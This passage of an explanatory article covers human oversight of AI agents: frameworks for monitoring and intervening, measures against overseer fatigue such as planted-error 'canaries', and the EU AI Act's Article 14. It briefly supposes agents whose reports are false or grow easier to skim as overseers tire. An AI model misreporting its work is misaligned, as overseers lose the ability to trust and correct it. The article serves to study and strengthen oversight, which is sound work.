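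*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) notes that other ways of helping overseers, such as training and confidence scores, have shown inconsistent benefits. It also cites cases in which operators did identify a system's errors, so poor oversight isn't inevitable.

### The overseer's whole job

An overseer who finds an error must also be able to act on it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe oversight as a repeated cycle in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Their framework came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law.

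In one of the researchers' examples, a program looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist notices that the program has missed a case, judges that the patient is in danger, overrides the result and corrects the report. If the same error keeps occurring, a safety officer can identify the pattern, and the hospital can stop using the program for the affected patients and tell the company that made it. The researchers call this longer-term work *systemic oversight*, distinguish it from real-time corrections, and add a third layer that enforces laws and contracts.

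To monitor an agent successfully, people must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a practical action to take. Checking these conditions helps to show where oversight failed. In the failed Magentic-UI pizza order, for example, the browser already showed that an item was missing, so a longer log would not have helped. In other cases, the person may notice the error and still approve the action because objecting would stop the work for an hour.

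The first three conditions mostly affect sensitivity, while willingness to intervene and the effort it takes mostly affect the threshold. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting outputs quickly. A clearer report may do little to improve oversight if managers judge overseers by how many outputs they approve.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three goals that "effective" can refer to. The least demanding is *handover*, in which a person takes over when the system fails. *Error detection* requires people to find and correct bad outputs. *Synergy*, the most demanding, requires the person and the system to do better together than either could alone.

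Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced accuracy when the AI was better than the people and improved it when the AI wasn't. As systems improve, overseers may therefore do more damage by overruling correct outputs unless they become more selective, which is another reason to count false alarms as well as hits. Oversight can still be useful, because an AI that is better on average may make a few dangerous errors that a person would catch.

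The researchers turned their framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring example revealed that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The template can therefore expose gaps in a plan, but the researchers didn't test whether organisations that use it catch more errors. They also say that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, which might need limits on their behaviour before deployment.

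### Protecting attention and skill

Mitchell and colleagues expect overseers to lose attention and skill. To counter this, they collect measures from automation research and add some of their own. Their article is a position paper, so they argue for these measures but don't test them on people who supervise agents. The table lists some of the measures with the evidence from other work.

| Measure | What the overseer or organisation does | Evidence from other work |
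|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Record a judgement before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" | Judging first and similar obstacles reduced over-reliance in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment |
| Limits on autonomy | Decide in advance which actions need approval | In Yan's experiment, rules that people wrote blocked fewer excessive actions than case-by-case approval |
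| Grouped review | Check a complete piece of work instead of each small step | Models of reviewer fatigue favour fewer requests, but they don't test grouping |
| Rotation and breaks | Change tasks, or share long periods of oversight | Reports of declining care give a reason to try this |
| Practice without the agent | Regularly do the underlying work unaided | Skill loss in other automated work gives a reason to try this |

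Friction therefore has the best direct support, though only from short experiments in which people made separate decisions. It may stop working once people have answered many questions. Developers who learned to click through approval requests may learn to type a stock answer to "what evidence would change your mind?"

Rotation addresses fatigue, which can stop reviewers from reading a command carefully, while practice maintains the skill they need to understand it. Practice also reduces the time saved by using an agent. If a developer works unaided one day in ten, the organisation loses about a tenth of that saving, and the benefit may appear only when something goes wrong.

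Mitchell and colleagues also propose ways to detect a decline. An organisation can track whether people spend less time on reviews while approving just as much, or whether they disagree with the agent less as its tasks become more complex. The researchers' new proposals include checking whether people ask for more information when the stakes rise, and whether the agent's reports become more confident or easier to skim as its overseer tires. The latter check could reveal the feedback loop they fear.

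Like approval and interruption rates, most of these signs look the same whether the overseer is paying less attention or has good reason to trust the agent. Planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call *canaries*, can help. The organisation inserts a known mistake into the agent's work, prevents it from doing real damage and records whether the overseer catches it. The share of planted errors the overseer catches is the hit rate, and the share of sound work they object to is the false alarm rate. The organisation can use these two rates to calculate the overseer's sensitivity and threshold.

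An organisation needs many canaries (planted errors) to learn much. If someone catches 16 of 20 in one month and 10 of 20 in the next, the difference could still be chance (p ≈ 0.10). The planted errors must also resemble real ones, since someone who catches an obvious error may miss a subtle one. Mitchell and colleagues add that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may work towards the measure instead of its purpose, as the Tetris trainers may have done with the uncertainty bar.

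The agent's reports need testing too, because an overseer may read every report carefully and still fail if the reports are false. An organisation can give the agent an impossible task, such as summarising a deleted file, and check whether it reports that the task can't be done. The organisation can also compare the agent's summaries with the raw record of its actions.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining measures, because some don't depend on the overseer's judgement at the time. For example, a scheduled break happens even if a tired overseer doesn't realise they need one. They also want to separate the overseer's role from that of anyone who benefits when the agent's work goes ahead. That is difficult for the many people who use an agent to do their own work and are its only overseer.

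### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the requirements, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, disregard, override or reverse them, and intervene in its operation. Many coding and web-browsing agents will fall outside the article because the Act doesn't class their uses as high-risk.

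Article 14 also names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system's output. But people can know about a bias and still show it, so a warning on the screen might satisfy the wording without changing how many errors overseers catch.

The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reported in July 2026 that the law with the new dates had taken effect.

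The article doesn't specify how many errors an overseer must catch, how much time they should have for each decision, or how a provider should test whether oversight works. Wilson and colleagues say the legal meaning of effective oversight is not yet clear. Gaube and colleagues add that compliance is hard to test, partly because the result depends on the people and the organisation as well as the system. There is also no standard level of human performance to compare with. Laux noted in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* that no general assessment of overseers' reliability was available.

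Some flexibility is reasonable, since an insulin pump and a hiring program need different kinds of oversight. But it also allows arrangements that meet the formal requirements while preventing little harm. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that adding a person to a decision doesn't in itself ensure better outcomes and shouldn't be used to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

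In the invented example, the overseer could understand the agent, override it and know about automation bias with either set of reports, but caught 16 harmful actions with one set and 10 with the other. Article 14 sets no minimum hit rate or maximum false alarm rate, so it doesn't settle whether either result is good enough. A provider could still measure how its own overseers perform by planting errors, and publish the hit and false alarm rates.
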